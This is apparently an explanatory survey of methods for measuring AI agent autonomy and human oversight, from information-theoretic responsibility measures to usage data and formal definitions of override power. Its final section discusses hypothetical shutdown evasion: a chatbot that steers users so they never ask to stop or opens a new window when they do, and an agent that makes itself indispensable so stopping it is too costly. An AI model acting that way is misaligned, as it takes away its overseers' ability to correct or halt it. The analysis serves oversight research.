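Let Z be the action that the person and the automation finally take between them. Douer and Meyer define the human share of responsibility for it as

Resp(Z) = H(Z | everything the automation measured, concluded and selected) / H(Z)

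The human's share of responsibility is 0 if the automation's variables completely determine the action, and 1 if the action is independent of them. "Responsibility" here means causal contribution, not legal liability or moral blame. When the automation's only relevant variable is a recommendation Y, the share is H(Z | Y) / H(Z), where Z is the action.

Suppose the invoice agent now recommends "pay" for half of the bills and "hold" for the other half, and the owner makes the final choice. In 10% of cases, chosen at random, she does the opposite of what the agent recommends. The final actions are still half "pay" and half "hold," so H(Z) = 1 bit. Once an observer knows the recommendation, there is a 90% chance that she followed it and a 10% chance that she did not:

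H(Z | Y) = −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

Her share is 0.469 / 1, or about 0.47. By this measure she accounts for nearly half of the outcome, although she adds only noise. The formula also gives odd results for other owners.

| What the owner does | Her share |
|---|---|
| Accepts every recommendation without reading it | 0 |
| Checks every bill carefully and finds that the agent is always right | 0 |
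| Departs from 10% of recommendations at random | 0.47 |
| Departs from the 10% that she has found to be wrong, equally often for "pay" and "hold" | 0.47 |
| Ignores the agent and tosses a coin | 1 |
| Always does the opposite of what the agent recommends | 0 |

The formula cannot distinguish the careless owner in the third row from the careful one in the fourth, because it measures how unpredictable the outcome remains once the recommendation is known, and that is the same for both. In the last row, the owner overrules the agent every time, but so regularly that the recommendation is enough to predict the outcome.

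Douer and Meyer's application avoids most of these cases by assuming a rational person who knows how good the automation is. They model a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or not, and an operator who has independent information and always has the final say. The model uses signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer can distinguish a real signal from noise. When the automation is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, the operator's share falls below 20%, and when it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero, because a rational operator rarely has reason to overrule it. If the operator weighs the possible mistakes very differently from the designers, the share rises, to between 40% and 50% in a case where it would otherwise be under 10%.

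These are calculations, so they don't show how real operators behave, but they give good reason to doubt that keeping a human in the loop guarantees the human much influence. Because the model ignores time, the operator's share is the same whether an engagement needs active approval or goes ahead unless the operator aborts it. Levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale would therefore get the same number, even if the person at level 6 had two seconds to object.

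To calculate the share, an assessor needs the joint probabilities of recommendations and outcomes, estimated over a period when neither the person nor the automation is changing. Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation over time when people are still learning. An owner whose agent makes ten payments a run would need many runs for a reliable estimate, and a new model version might make the old runs useless.

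The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it is a share of the uncertainty in a particular task, so results from different tasks aren't directly comparable. If an agent recommends paying every bill and the owner refuses one in a hundred, her share is 1, because the constant recommendation gives no clue to which bill she will refuse. Yet the total uncertainty she accounts for is only 0.08 bits. The calculation also leaves out the amounts of money, so her share is the same whether the refused bill is for 40 euros or 40,000.

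### What the agent's own past determines

Information theory can also be applied to the agent itself. Bertschinger and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, tentatively propose measuring how much a system's previous state says about its next one, beyond what the history of its environment already says. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, writes the measure as

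Aₘ = H(Vₜ | Eₜ₋₁, …, Eₜ₋ₘ) − H(Vₜ | Vₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁, …, Eₜ₋ₘ)

where Vₜ is the state of the system at time t, Eₜ is the state of its environment, and m is the number of past steps of the environment that the assessor takes into account. The first term is the uncertainty about the system's next state for someone who has watched only the environment. The second is the uncertainty left after also learning the system's previous state. A simpler version, A*, leaves the environment out and takes only the information that consecutive states share.

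Four imaginary lights show what this counts. Where the environment sends a signal, it does so at random in half of the steps.

| How the light works | A₁, in bits | A*, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| It comes on one step after a signal and is otherwise off | 0 | 0 |
| It comes on or stays off at random | 0 | 0 |
| It alternates between on and off, whatever happens around it | 1 | 1 |
| It switches when a signal arrives and otherwise stays as it is | 1 | 0 |

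Unlike the responsibility model, this measure does not count noise as autonomy, as the second light shows. The first light scores zero because the environment determines it completely. The fourth is harder to judge because someone who knows both the signal and the light's previous position can predict its next position exactly, but knowing only one of them does not help. According to Bertschinger and colleagues, Aₘ works well when the system cannot influence its environment and the two do not interact in this way. They recommend A* when the system fully controls its environment.

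An AI agent is in between, because it both changes its environment and responds to it. For example, it edits the ledger, then reads it and acts on what it finds. Observation alone doesn't show whether the agent or the environment caused the regularities in such a loop. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore define a causal version of the measure for systems whose structure of interactions is known. Albantakis describes the general method of setting the system to chosen states and seeing what follows. Cases like the fourth light remain unsolved, because neither side caused the result alone.

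Memory raises a further problem. Bertschinger (2009), in a research report also titled *Autonomy*, finds that autonomy in this sense is closely related to memory. Suppose a device stores the last two signals it received. With m = 1, the older signal counts as something the device contributed, and the device scores 1 bit. With m = 2, the assessor can see where that signal came from, and the score drops to 0. Likewise, an invoice agent following an instruction its owner gave last month would seem autonomous or obedient depending on how far back the assessor looks. Albantakis leaves open whether memory of the environment should add to a system's autonomy.

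For a principal, the main weakness is that the formula treats her as part of the environment, together with the bank statements and the bills. An agent that ignored all of these and repeated a fixed cycle of actions could score higher than one that took careful account of them, even though she wants the latter. The measure also requires the probabilities of the agent's internal states. Albantakis can calculate these for very small artificial networks that evolved in simulation to find their way around a space. A language model has far too many internal states for that, so an assessor would have to choose a simpler description of them, and the result would depend on that choice. Even for the small networks, Albantakis notes that values estimated from observed activity depend on the task environment and are not intrinsic to the agent.

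### Choosing the cheapest level

A more practical use of numbers is to help a principal decide what an agent may do alone. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes systems that plan how much autonomy to use at each step. Its example has four levels. At level 0 a person performs the action, at level 1 the system needs approval beforehand, at level 2 it acts while a person watches and can take over, and at level 3 it acts alone.

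The system estimates the cost of each level from three parts: the ordinary cost of the action, a cost attached to operating at that level, and the cost to the person of helping. In the simplest case it adds them, with weights. It also estimates how likely the person is to approve, refuse or take over. The best level for an action a in a situation s is then

χ(s, a) = the level l that minimises q(s, a, l)

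where q is the expected total cost of finishing the task after taking the action at that level, given how the person really responds. (The full version of s includes the level at which the system has just been operating.)

As a simplified example, suppose 1% of the invoice agent's payments are wrong, and each wrong payment loses 400 euros for good. Letting the agent pay without asking then costs an expected 4 euros per payment. If asking the owner takes 2 euros' worth of her time and she catches every error, the agent should ask. If the error rate drops to 0.2%, the expected loss falls to 80 cents and the agent should pay without asking. A mistake in reading a file does almost no harm, so the agent should never ask before reading one. The calculation gives a separate answer for each kind of action, which suits a system that combines harmless steps with risky ones.

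Basich and colleagues tested their method in simulation on a robot that delivers parcels across a campus, through doors and over crosswalks. The robot could not tell in advance which doors it was allowed to open, and had to learn from people's responses. In the first episode, it asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions and took 41.7% alone. By episode 150, it took 87.5% alone and left 12.5% to a person. It needed about 275 responses to learn this, mostly in the early episodes. The robot had to get a person's permission before trying a level of autonomy that its current settings did not allow.

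Coverage more than doubled during the experiment, which was good here because the robot had learned where it needed help. An outside assessor who saw only the two percentages would not know that. The levels are hard to compare between tasks or firms. For example, two owners with the same agent and the same bills should choose different levels if one owner's time is worth ten times as much as the other's. An assessor also has to measure every harm in the same unit as the owner's time, which is easy for a 400-euro payment but much harder for a breach of a supplier's confidence.

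The best level of autonomy also depends on what people believe about the system. Basich and colleagues say that competence, as they define it, belongs to the person and the machine together, and that a person can reduce it by misjudging the system. Their proof that the system eventually finds the best level assumes that the person responds consistently and that the pattern of responses does not change. Even a consistent person's responses can mislead a system that lacks information she has. If a robot can open only doors that need pushing, but cannot tell them from doors that need pulling, her correct responses will appear random given what it can detect, and it will settle at a low level of autonomy.

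An owner who approves everything without reading it causes the opposite error. The system learns that approval is certain, so asking leads to the same results as acting alone but takes up her time. Level 3 therefore becomes the best option, and when the system asks permission to try it, she will presumably approve that too. Until then, her coverage figure for payments would have been 0%, since she signed every one, but her share under the responsibility model would already have been zero.

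## What usage data show about autonomy

Companies that run AI models hold records of how people supervise agents in real work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses such records for agents that run on Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Claude Code is Anthropic's own coding agent, so the researchers could follow its sessions from start to finish. They also randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude. These calls came from thousands of customers, but each was analyzed in isolation. Because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, Claude did most of the classifying, and they checked its judgments against internal data where they could.

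### How long Claude works before it stops

A turn in Claude Code starts when Claude begins work and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that it fell because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which changed the mix of sessions, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

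Ordinary use hardly changed, and Anthropic's finding that Claude Code was working alone for longer applies to very few turns. Those turns still matter for oversight because an agent can do a lot in 45 minutes before anyone looks at what it has done.

Turn length resembles neglect time (how long a person can safely ignore a machine), but a turn also ends when the job is finished. If the invoice agent takes a minute to reconcile one supplier's account correctly, the turn lasts only that minute, even if the owner could safely have left the agent alone all day.

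Turn length also depends on speed. Anthropic has released a fast mode for its Opus 4.6 model that generates output 2.5 times as fast. If a 45-minute turn consisted entirely of generating output, fast mode would cut it to 18 minutes, although Claude would make the same decisions with no more supervision. Parallel subagents also shorten turns. If three of them each read documents for ten minutes at the same time, the turn takes ten minutes instead of thirty. More ambitious tasks lengthen turns. Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy and says that it can measure only the net result of these changes. Jellyfish Research, in *AI Agent Autonomy*, also sorts Claude Code's work by turn length, but it counts a turn as everything between two human inputs and does not define autonomy.

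Anthropic infers from the longest turns that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a deployment overhang. It argues that if turn length depended only on capability, the curve would have jumped with each new model, but it rose smoothly. The smooth rise is some evidence for an overhang, but the curve shows a seven-day average and people may switch to new models gradually, both of which would smooth out a jump.

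Anthropic also looked at how its own staff used Claude Code. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The doubling suggests that Claude itself improved over those months, so it doesn't follow that the August version could have managed with less help.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

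At the time of the study, Claude Code by default asked the user to approve each action, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions chose this in about 20% of their sessions, and people with 750 sessions in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

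People can trust an agent more and also stop it more often. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how they supervise. If the invoice agent is about to make four mistakes in a morning, an owner who approves every step can refuse all four at the prompt without interrupting. If she instead lets the agent run and watches it, she has to interrupt four times to prevent the same mistakes. Letting it run greatly increases the agent's coverage, the share of decisions it makes without her, but she corrects it just as much.

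Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent. That is plausible, but the rates alone don't establish it. As Anthropic notes, experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Their turns may also be longer. If new users' turns last one minute and experienced users' turns last three, experienced users would interrupt less often per hour of the agent's work, because interrupting 9% of their turns would mean one interruption every 33 minutes, compared with one every 20 minutes for new users, who interrupt 5%. Some experienced users may also approve everything and leave, while others watch closely and account for most of the interruptions.

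The experienced users in this comparison also probably differed from the average newcomer from the start. The comparison includes only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Part of the rise in auto-approval may therefore reflect which people keep using the product rather than what they learn from using it.

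A product's default settings also affect usage data. According to The Daily AI Digest's *D.A.D. Week In Review* (2026), Anthropic decided to make "auto mode" the default for most Claude Code subscribers from August 14, 2026. In this mode, a classifier reviews tool calls and approves most of them without asking the user. Simon Willison, a software developer, considers this better than constant requests for approval, because people get tired of clicking "OK" every few steps. But manual approvals will fall after the change even if users trust Claude no more than before, so figures from before and after it are not directly comparable. Researchers must also decide whether approval by a classifier counts as supervision.

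Recorded approvals can be a formality, so *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long people take to approve an action and how often they edit or reject one.

### Who makes which decisions

Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), comes closer to measuring autonomy directly. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier lists the meaningful decisions in each session and attributes each one to Claude or the user. It separates planning, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, from execution, such as which files to change and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

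A single figure for Claude's coverage, the share of all decisions it makes, would hide how the user and Claude divide planning and execution. Suppose the user makes 70% of planning decisions and 20% of execution decisions in each of two sessions. In a session with 10 planning and 40 execution decisions, the user makes 7 + 8 = 15 of the 50, so Claude's coverage is 70%. In a session with 40 planning and 10 execution decisions, the user makes 28 + 2 = 30 of the 50, so Claude's coverage is 40%.

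Anthropic also counted the actions Claude took after each user prompt. The average was about 10, but it was about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. The action count is based on the structure of the session, while the attribution of decisions is based on its content, so their agreement is some evidence that both capture something about autonomy.

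An AI system can take many actions per prompt and still have little discretion. Claude took about 12 actions per prompt in sessions with expert users and about five with novices. The difference remained when Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, the value of the task, the model family and other factors. But the classifier rated people as more expert partly because they gave more precise directions. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but can state exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce. Her prompt may start a long run of actions in which Claude has little left to decide. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms, she has delegated a lot of work but not much discretion.

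The study excludes non-interactive use, including automated jobs that nobody steers as they run. Anthropic says non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity, so the averages probably understate how much Claude decides across all its uses.

### Tool calls without their sessions

Most agents that other companies build are harder to study because Anthropic has no reliable way to link their API requests into sessions. If the invoice agent used the API, its 100 tool calls would reach Anthropic as separate requests. Each might include some context, such as the instructions and the conversation so far, that Claude could use to judge whether a person seemed to be involved. But Anthropic couldn't reliably tell whether the calls belonged to one run or several, or how many the agent made between approvals. It also couldn't see whether many harmless-looking edits added up to a large change.

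In the February study, Claude judged that 73% of the sampled calls had a human in the loop in some way. A larger share, 80%, came from agents with at least one safeguard, but these safeguards include restricted permissions, which don't require anyone to be present. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. To explain the difference, Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who give Claude more independence, may bring more of the complex tasks.

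These figures are probably too high. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported a person when there was none. For example, a transcript may contain a user's message only because the agent is moderating it. Suppose Claude never missed a person but wrongly reported one in 10% of the calls that had none. The true share behind a reported 73% would then be 70%. With an error rate of 30%, it would be about 61%. If such errors are more common for some kinds of task, they also distort the gap between 87% and 67%.

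A random sample of calls also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. If one firm's agent makes 1,000 calls a day and ten other firms' agents make 10 each, about 91% of the sampled calls will come from the first firm. The 73% is a share of calls, not of agents or companies. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sample, partly because editing files repeatedly takes many calls.

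The same problem affects the finding that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. That is about 8,000 calls in the sample. Because reading a file counts as much as sending an email to a customer, the percentage doesn't show how much harm those calls could do. Anthropic also can't tell whether a financial trade that Claude orders takes place, so some of the calls may have had no real effect. In other cases, a person may review the agent's output later, where Anthropic can't see it.

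Claude also scored each call's autonomy and risk from 1 to 10, without fixed criteria for each number. A low autonomy score means the agent appears to follow explicit human instructions, and a high score means it appears to operate independently. A group of calls that automatically checked whether systems were working averaged 8.0 for autonomy, while a group that retrieved patients' medical records for users averaged 3.2. The automated checks may involve very little choice, so a high score can mean only that no person was involved at the time. Anthropic recommends using the scores to compare actions and not reading much into any single number.

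### What the model, the user and the product contribute

Anthropic concludes that an agent's autonomy in practice depends jointly on the model, the user and the product. The model affects it by deciding whether to continue or ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. When Claude stopped itself, 35% of the time it was to offer a choice between approaches. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). These percentages also come from Claude's own classification. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

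Users affect an agent's autonomy by choosing the task and how to supervise it, but the product limits that choice. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, applies Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy to their designs. It puts regular chat at level 1 and "deep research" at levels 3 to 5, although one product may offer both. Two browser agents in the survey, from Browser Use and Perplexity, gave users no way to get involved during a task. In a comparison of interruption rates across products, these agents would score zero however little their users trusted them.

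The claim that autonomy is jointly produced fits these facts and explains why nobody can determine an agent's autonomy from its model alone. It doesn't quantify each contribution, and Anthropic observed users, models and approval settings all changing at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. To estimate them, a researcher could give the same users the same model under different approval settings, then change the model and keep the settings fixed.

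It nevertheless concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells the products that such a rule would affect. Its data show that experienced users often prefer another form of supervision, but not whether that form prevents more harm.

### What an inspector can learn from code

An evaluator can learn what an agent is set up to do by reading its code, without waiting for usage data. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon et al. (2025) propose scoring the orchestration code, the part of the harness that runs and coordinates the agents. They score attributes in two categories, impact (the actions available to the agent and the environment in which it can take them) and oversight (the orchestration, any human in the loop, and observability). They demonstrate the approach on AutoGen,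 a framework for building agents, and on selected applications.

Code inspection avoids the cost of running the agent and the risk that it will do damage during a test. Before the first invoice arrives, someone inspecting the small firm's harness would find the approval step for payments and could see that the subagent's calls don't reach the log. Unlike Anthropic with its API data, she would also know how the parts of the system fit together.

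Someone inspecting the code couldn't tell whether the owner reads what she approves, or how often the model will ask a question. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary evaluation but object that it doesn't capture how users and agents interact. Their assisted evaluation is meant to capture this. Cihon and colleagues' scheme also counts observability as an attribute of autonomy, so better logging alone could change a combined score, as it does on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

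### How long a task the model can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the capabilities of AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half of the time. A task's length is the time a human expert needs for it, which METR uses as a measure of difficulty. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, by Second Thoughts, describes how METR combined tasks of very different difficulty. Some are single steps in software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and others are research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

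By METR's measure, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code was about 42 minutes. These figures measure different things, so the gap between them isn't the amount of autonomy that people leave unused. The horizon is based on how long a task takes a person, and a model may need only a few minutes for the same task. In METR's tests, no user interrupts the model or answers its questions, and its mistakes have no consequences outside the test.

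The time horizon therefore measures capability, and it would stay the same whatever approvals the owner of the small firm required. Capability is often confused with autonomy, and Lassiter and Bent found that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. The horizon can still help the owner decide how large a task to hand over, though a 50% success rate is far too low for paying invoices.

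METR's method also has an upper limit. A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half of the time, so evaluators need tasks long enough for it to fail often. If it completes most of the longest ones, they learn only that its horizon is longer than those tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, near the most METR could measure without new tasks. Two models with very different horizons above about 16 hours could therefore look much the same. Anthropic writes that Mythos Preview "could work for" that long, which makes the figure sound like running time rather than task length.

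### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's own AI research and development its models perform. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index along with measures of how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power. As Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without a human in the loop. At AL3, AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" work at this level.

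Anthropic used its own models to rate work from internal records, including Slack messages. Claude led 26% of the measured work in August (AL4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, so at least 64% was at AL3. None had reached AL5.

The index describes real work that people and models did together, unlike a time horizon. But the step from AL3 to AL4 combines a larger share of the task for the model with looser supervision. A manager who reviews every result and one who glances at a weekly summary might both count as supervising. The percentage also depends on how the raters divide research into pieces and weight each piece, and a newer rating model might set a different threshold for AL4. In the February study, Claude tended to find human involvement where there was none. The same error here would make the index too low, while records that credit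 Claude with a colleague's idea would make it too high. Outside researchers could check the index by rating a sample of the same records without seeing Claude's ratings.

Outside scrutiny of this kind is difficult even with good access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses a related question, how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The speed of research also doesn't measure how much of it Claude leads, since a laboratory could double its pace with tools that researchers direct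 closely, and Claude could lead many projects that are slow.

### Recording how people delegate

People's answers about how they use agents can be hard to interpret. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of eleven teams in a software organisation, 32 of 33 respondents to one questionnaire selected at least one capability, such as editing files or running commands, when asked "Can the agent execute actions?" Their answers don't show whether they used those capabilities or only had them available, or how much supervision the agent received.

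In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) asked 56 participants, mostly engineering students, to watch seven short videos and inspect an AI system's answers to questions about them. After each video, participants rated their trust from 0 to 4, then said whether, for a similar task, they would reject the system's help, use it and check the result, or delegate fully.

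In 230 of the 392 trials, participants chose to check, and in 48 they chose to delegate fully. When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, the odds that they would choose a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times as high. Yet in 37 of the 64 trials with the highest trust rating, they still chose to check, so trust alone doesn't show how much supervision a person intends to keep. Participants also became more willing to delegate as the session went on, even after Chiatti and colleagues adjusted for trust. This resembles the rise in auto-approval among experienced Claude Code users, but here it happened within a session of about 15 minutes, and fatigue or familiarity could explain it.

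These were intentions, and people may act differently when they are busy. Chiatti and colleagues therefore propose recording "enacted delegation traces", which show what part of a task a person hands over, what they check afterwards, and whether and how they take control back. They have not yet tested these traces. A trace would link an approval to what happened next, which Anthropic can't reliably do from its customers' API calls.

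It would also need a precise rule for what counts as an intervention. *HERA* (2026), an assessment of an agent that measures quantum devices, counts every message the operator sends after granting the agent autonomy, except one resent unchanged after a service outage. Two people counting interventions from the same log should get the same number, but a message of thanks would count as much as an order to stop. Active time excludes periods when the agent is idle because of an outage or is waiting for the operator, while wall-clock time includes them. If the invoice agent worked for 20 minutes and waited three hours for the owner to approve a payment, the active time would be 20 minutes and the wall-clock time 3 hours 20 minutes.

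## Formal definitions of the power to override

Usage records show how often people interrupted an agent, but not whether they could have done so at other times. If an owner has never stopped her invoice agent, the log looks the same whether or not she could have. A definition of a principal's power to override therefore has to state what would happen if she gave the order to stop. Researchers have built such definitions from control theory, causal models of a shutdown request, and the philosophy of moral responsibility.

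### Which outputs a person can reach

Control theory describes a system by its state, the inputs that change the state, and a readout, which is the quantity someone measures. For a heated room, these could be the temperature of the air and walls, the radiator setting, and the thermometer reading. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation with a generative model in the same way. The state starts as an opening text x₀ and then becomes whatever the model generates. The inputs u are the user's messages. The readout y is a value measured from each reply, such as its length or formality.

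The reachable set contains every value that some sequence of inputs can produce after t turns from a given start:

R(x₀, U, t) = {y : some inputs u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ in U give yₜ = y}

Here U is the set of inputs that the user can send. The system is controllable on a set of outputs if, for some t, the user can reach all of them from every starting state. Suppose a user can get sentences of two, three or five words from a chatbot when the conversation opens with "Hello", but only two or three words when it opens with "Hey". The chatbot is controllable on {2, 3} but not on {2, 3, 5}, because the user can't get a five-word sentence after "Hey".

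For the invoice agent, the readout could be whether the firm has paid a disputed bill. While the payment waits for approval, the owner can reach both "paid" and "not paid". Once the bank's transfer is final, no message from her can change the readout to "not paid". To override the agent, she needs to be able to reach one acceptable output, such as a halt, from any state the agent may get into, including awkward ones. Full controllability would cover a larger set of outputs.

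Nobody can try every message, so Cheng and colleagues sample inputs at random and record what comes out. They divide a continuous readout into N bins and ignore any bin that the inputs produce with a probability below p. To find all the other bins with a probability of at least 1 − δ, a tester needs m samples, where

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

One sample misses a given bin with probability at most 1 − p, so m independent samples all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)^m. The chance of missing at least one of the N bins is therefore at most N(1 − p)^m. Setting this to δ or less and solving for m gives the second term. With ten bins and δ = p = 0.05, log(0.005) / log(0.95) is about 103.3, so the tester needs 104 samples to guarantee 95%. The bound requires no knowledge of the model's internals. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the procedure 200 times on a language model, 104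 samples met the guarantee, and about 40 would have been enough.

Those 104 samples cover a single starting state. To estimate controllability, the tester repeats the sampling from many starting states and keeps only the outputs that turn up for all of them. Cheng and colleagues aim for outputs that the user can reach from at least 90% of starting states. Their formulas require 64 starting states with 198 samples each, or 12,672 conversations, to test one property of one model. This assumes ten bins, their other settings, and the 5% risk of error split about equally between choosing the starting states and sampling from each.

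They ran such tests on three small language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. A simulated user asked for text with a certain property. When the text missed the target, an automatic reply described the error and asked the model to try again, for up to five turns. The table shows how much of the requested range the user could reach when the first request included five examples.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
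|---|---|---|---|
| Formality, from 0 to 1 | part | all | all |
| Text of 1 to 10 characters | less than 80% | less than 80% | 80% |
| Average word length, from 2 to 10 | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| An even or an odd number | part | all | part |

Without the examples, none of the models covered the full range of formality. Feedback also didn't reliably bring a model closer to the target. When the user asked for 96.31% formality, Qwen3-4B produced a text that scored 99.72%. The user complained four times that the text was too formal, but the model's fifth attempt was identical to its second, which had scored 99.64%. Larger Qwen models did better, but without examples even the one with 14 billion parameters missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for text of random formality.

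SmolLM3-3B usually gave the right kind of number, even or odd, but it still failed the controllability test, which depends on the results from each starting point rather than the average. The same distinction matters for stop orders, because an agent might obey 99% of them overall but fail nearly every time in one situation, such as halfway through a batch of payments.

The definition counts an outcome as reachable if some input produces it, even if the user can't tell which input that is. A test by Cheng and colleagues shows this weakness. They asked image models for pictures with a given colour saturation. Two models, FLUX-s and SDXL, produced the whole range, so every level was reachable, but the correlation between the level requested and the level produced was below 0.1. Under the same definition, an owner can stop an agent even if it halts only when it reads one sentence she would never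 think of. Cheng and colleagues therefore also report how closely the outputs follow the requests.

Random sampling can lead to the opposite mistake. If each sampled message has a 1 in 100 chance of stopping the agent, a sample of 104 will include no message that stops it about 35% of the time, even though an owner who knows the command can use it whenever she likes.

The results are weak evidence of how often an agent would obey a stop order. Cheng and colleagues used starting conversations unrelated to the task, whereas a stop order usually contradicts what the agent is already doing. They cite earlier evidence that language models need a longer interaction when prompts conflict with the task. Their guarantees also hold only for the inputs, starting states and readout the tester chose.

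### Whether the agent would stop when asked

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) considers only the order to shut down. In its model, the agent acts, the human decides whether to request a shutdown, and the agent responds. H = 0 means that the human requests a shutdown, and S = 0 means that the agent and any subagents have shut down. U is the value of the outcome to the human, where zero is neutral. Unlike the earlier off-switch game, the model allows for any pattern of human behaviour, including irrational behaviour.

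Their running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It might steer the conversation so that the user never asks to stop, or open a new window when he does. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the human requests a shutdown, the agent is certain to shut down.
- **Vigilance:** the agent's behaviour leaves the human certain to request a shutdown whenever, given what the human knows, continuing has a lower expected value than shutting down. Extra requests are allowed.
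- **Caution:** E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Shutting the agent down leaves the human no worse off than neutral, on average.

The "do" in the first condition means that the request comes from outside the model, whether or not the human would have made it. Without it, a chatbot that talked every user out of leaving would count as obedient, because it would never receive a request that it could disobey. An evaluator therefore has to give stop orders at moments when the owner wouldn't have, since a log of past orders isn't enough to establish obedience.

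Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable agent is beneficial, meaning that its expected value to the human is at least zero. If continuing looks worse than shutting down, given what the human knows when deciding, a vigilant human requests a shutdown and an obedient agent complies, so the human gets the value of a shutdown. If continuing looks at least as good, the human gets at least that value whether or not they request a shutdown. The overall expected value is therefore never below that of shutting down, which caution guarantees is at least zero.

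Suppose half of the invoice agent's runs go well and save the owner 100 euros' worth of work. In the other half, the agent is about to pay a batch of bills twice, which would cost her 300 euros. She can tell from the log which kind of run it is, and stopping the agent costs her nothing.

| Situation | Good run | Bad run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | +100 | 0 | +50 |
| The agent ignores stop orders | +100 | −300 | −100 |
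| The owner never reads the log or stops the agent | +100 | −300 | −100 |
| Stopping the agent costs 500 euros | +100 | −300 | −100 |

The last row shows why caution is necessary, since an agent can escape shutdown just by making itself indispensable. Suppose the agent has moved the accounts into a format that only it can read, so that stopping it would cost 500 euros. The owner watches closely and the agent would obey her, but she lets it lose 300 euros because stopping it would cost more.

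Vigilance is a weaker condition than the word suggests, because it depends only on what the human knows. If just one run in five went badly, an owner who knew nothing about individual runs could expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 euros from each, so she could let every run continue and still count as vigilant. With a readable log, she could stop the bad runs and expect 80 euros per run. She can therefore meet the condition with very poor observability, even though it costs her 60 euros a run.

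Carey and Everitt stress that shutdown instructability is a joint property of the agent and the human. If the owner goes on holiday and a colleague who doesn't understand the log takes over, the firm may lose the property without anyone changing the agent. So a developer can't certify the property for all customers by testing the agent with its own engineers. The developer can test only obedience in advance, and even that requires deciding what counts as shutting down. Cutting the power may be dangerous if the agent runs an electricity network, and useless if it has passed its work to others.

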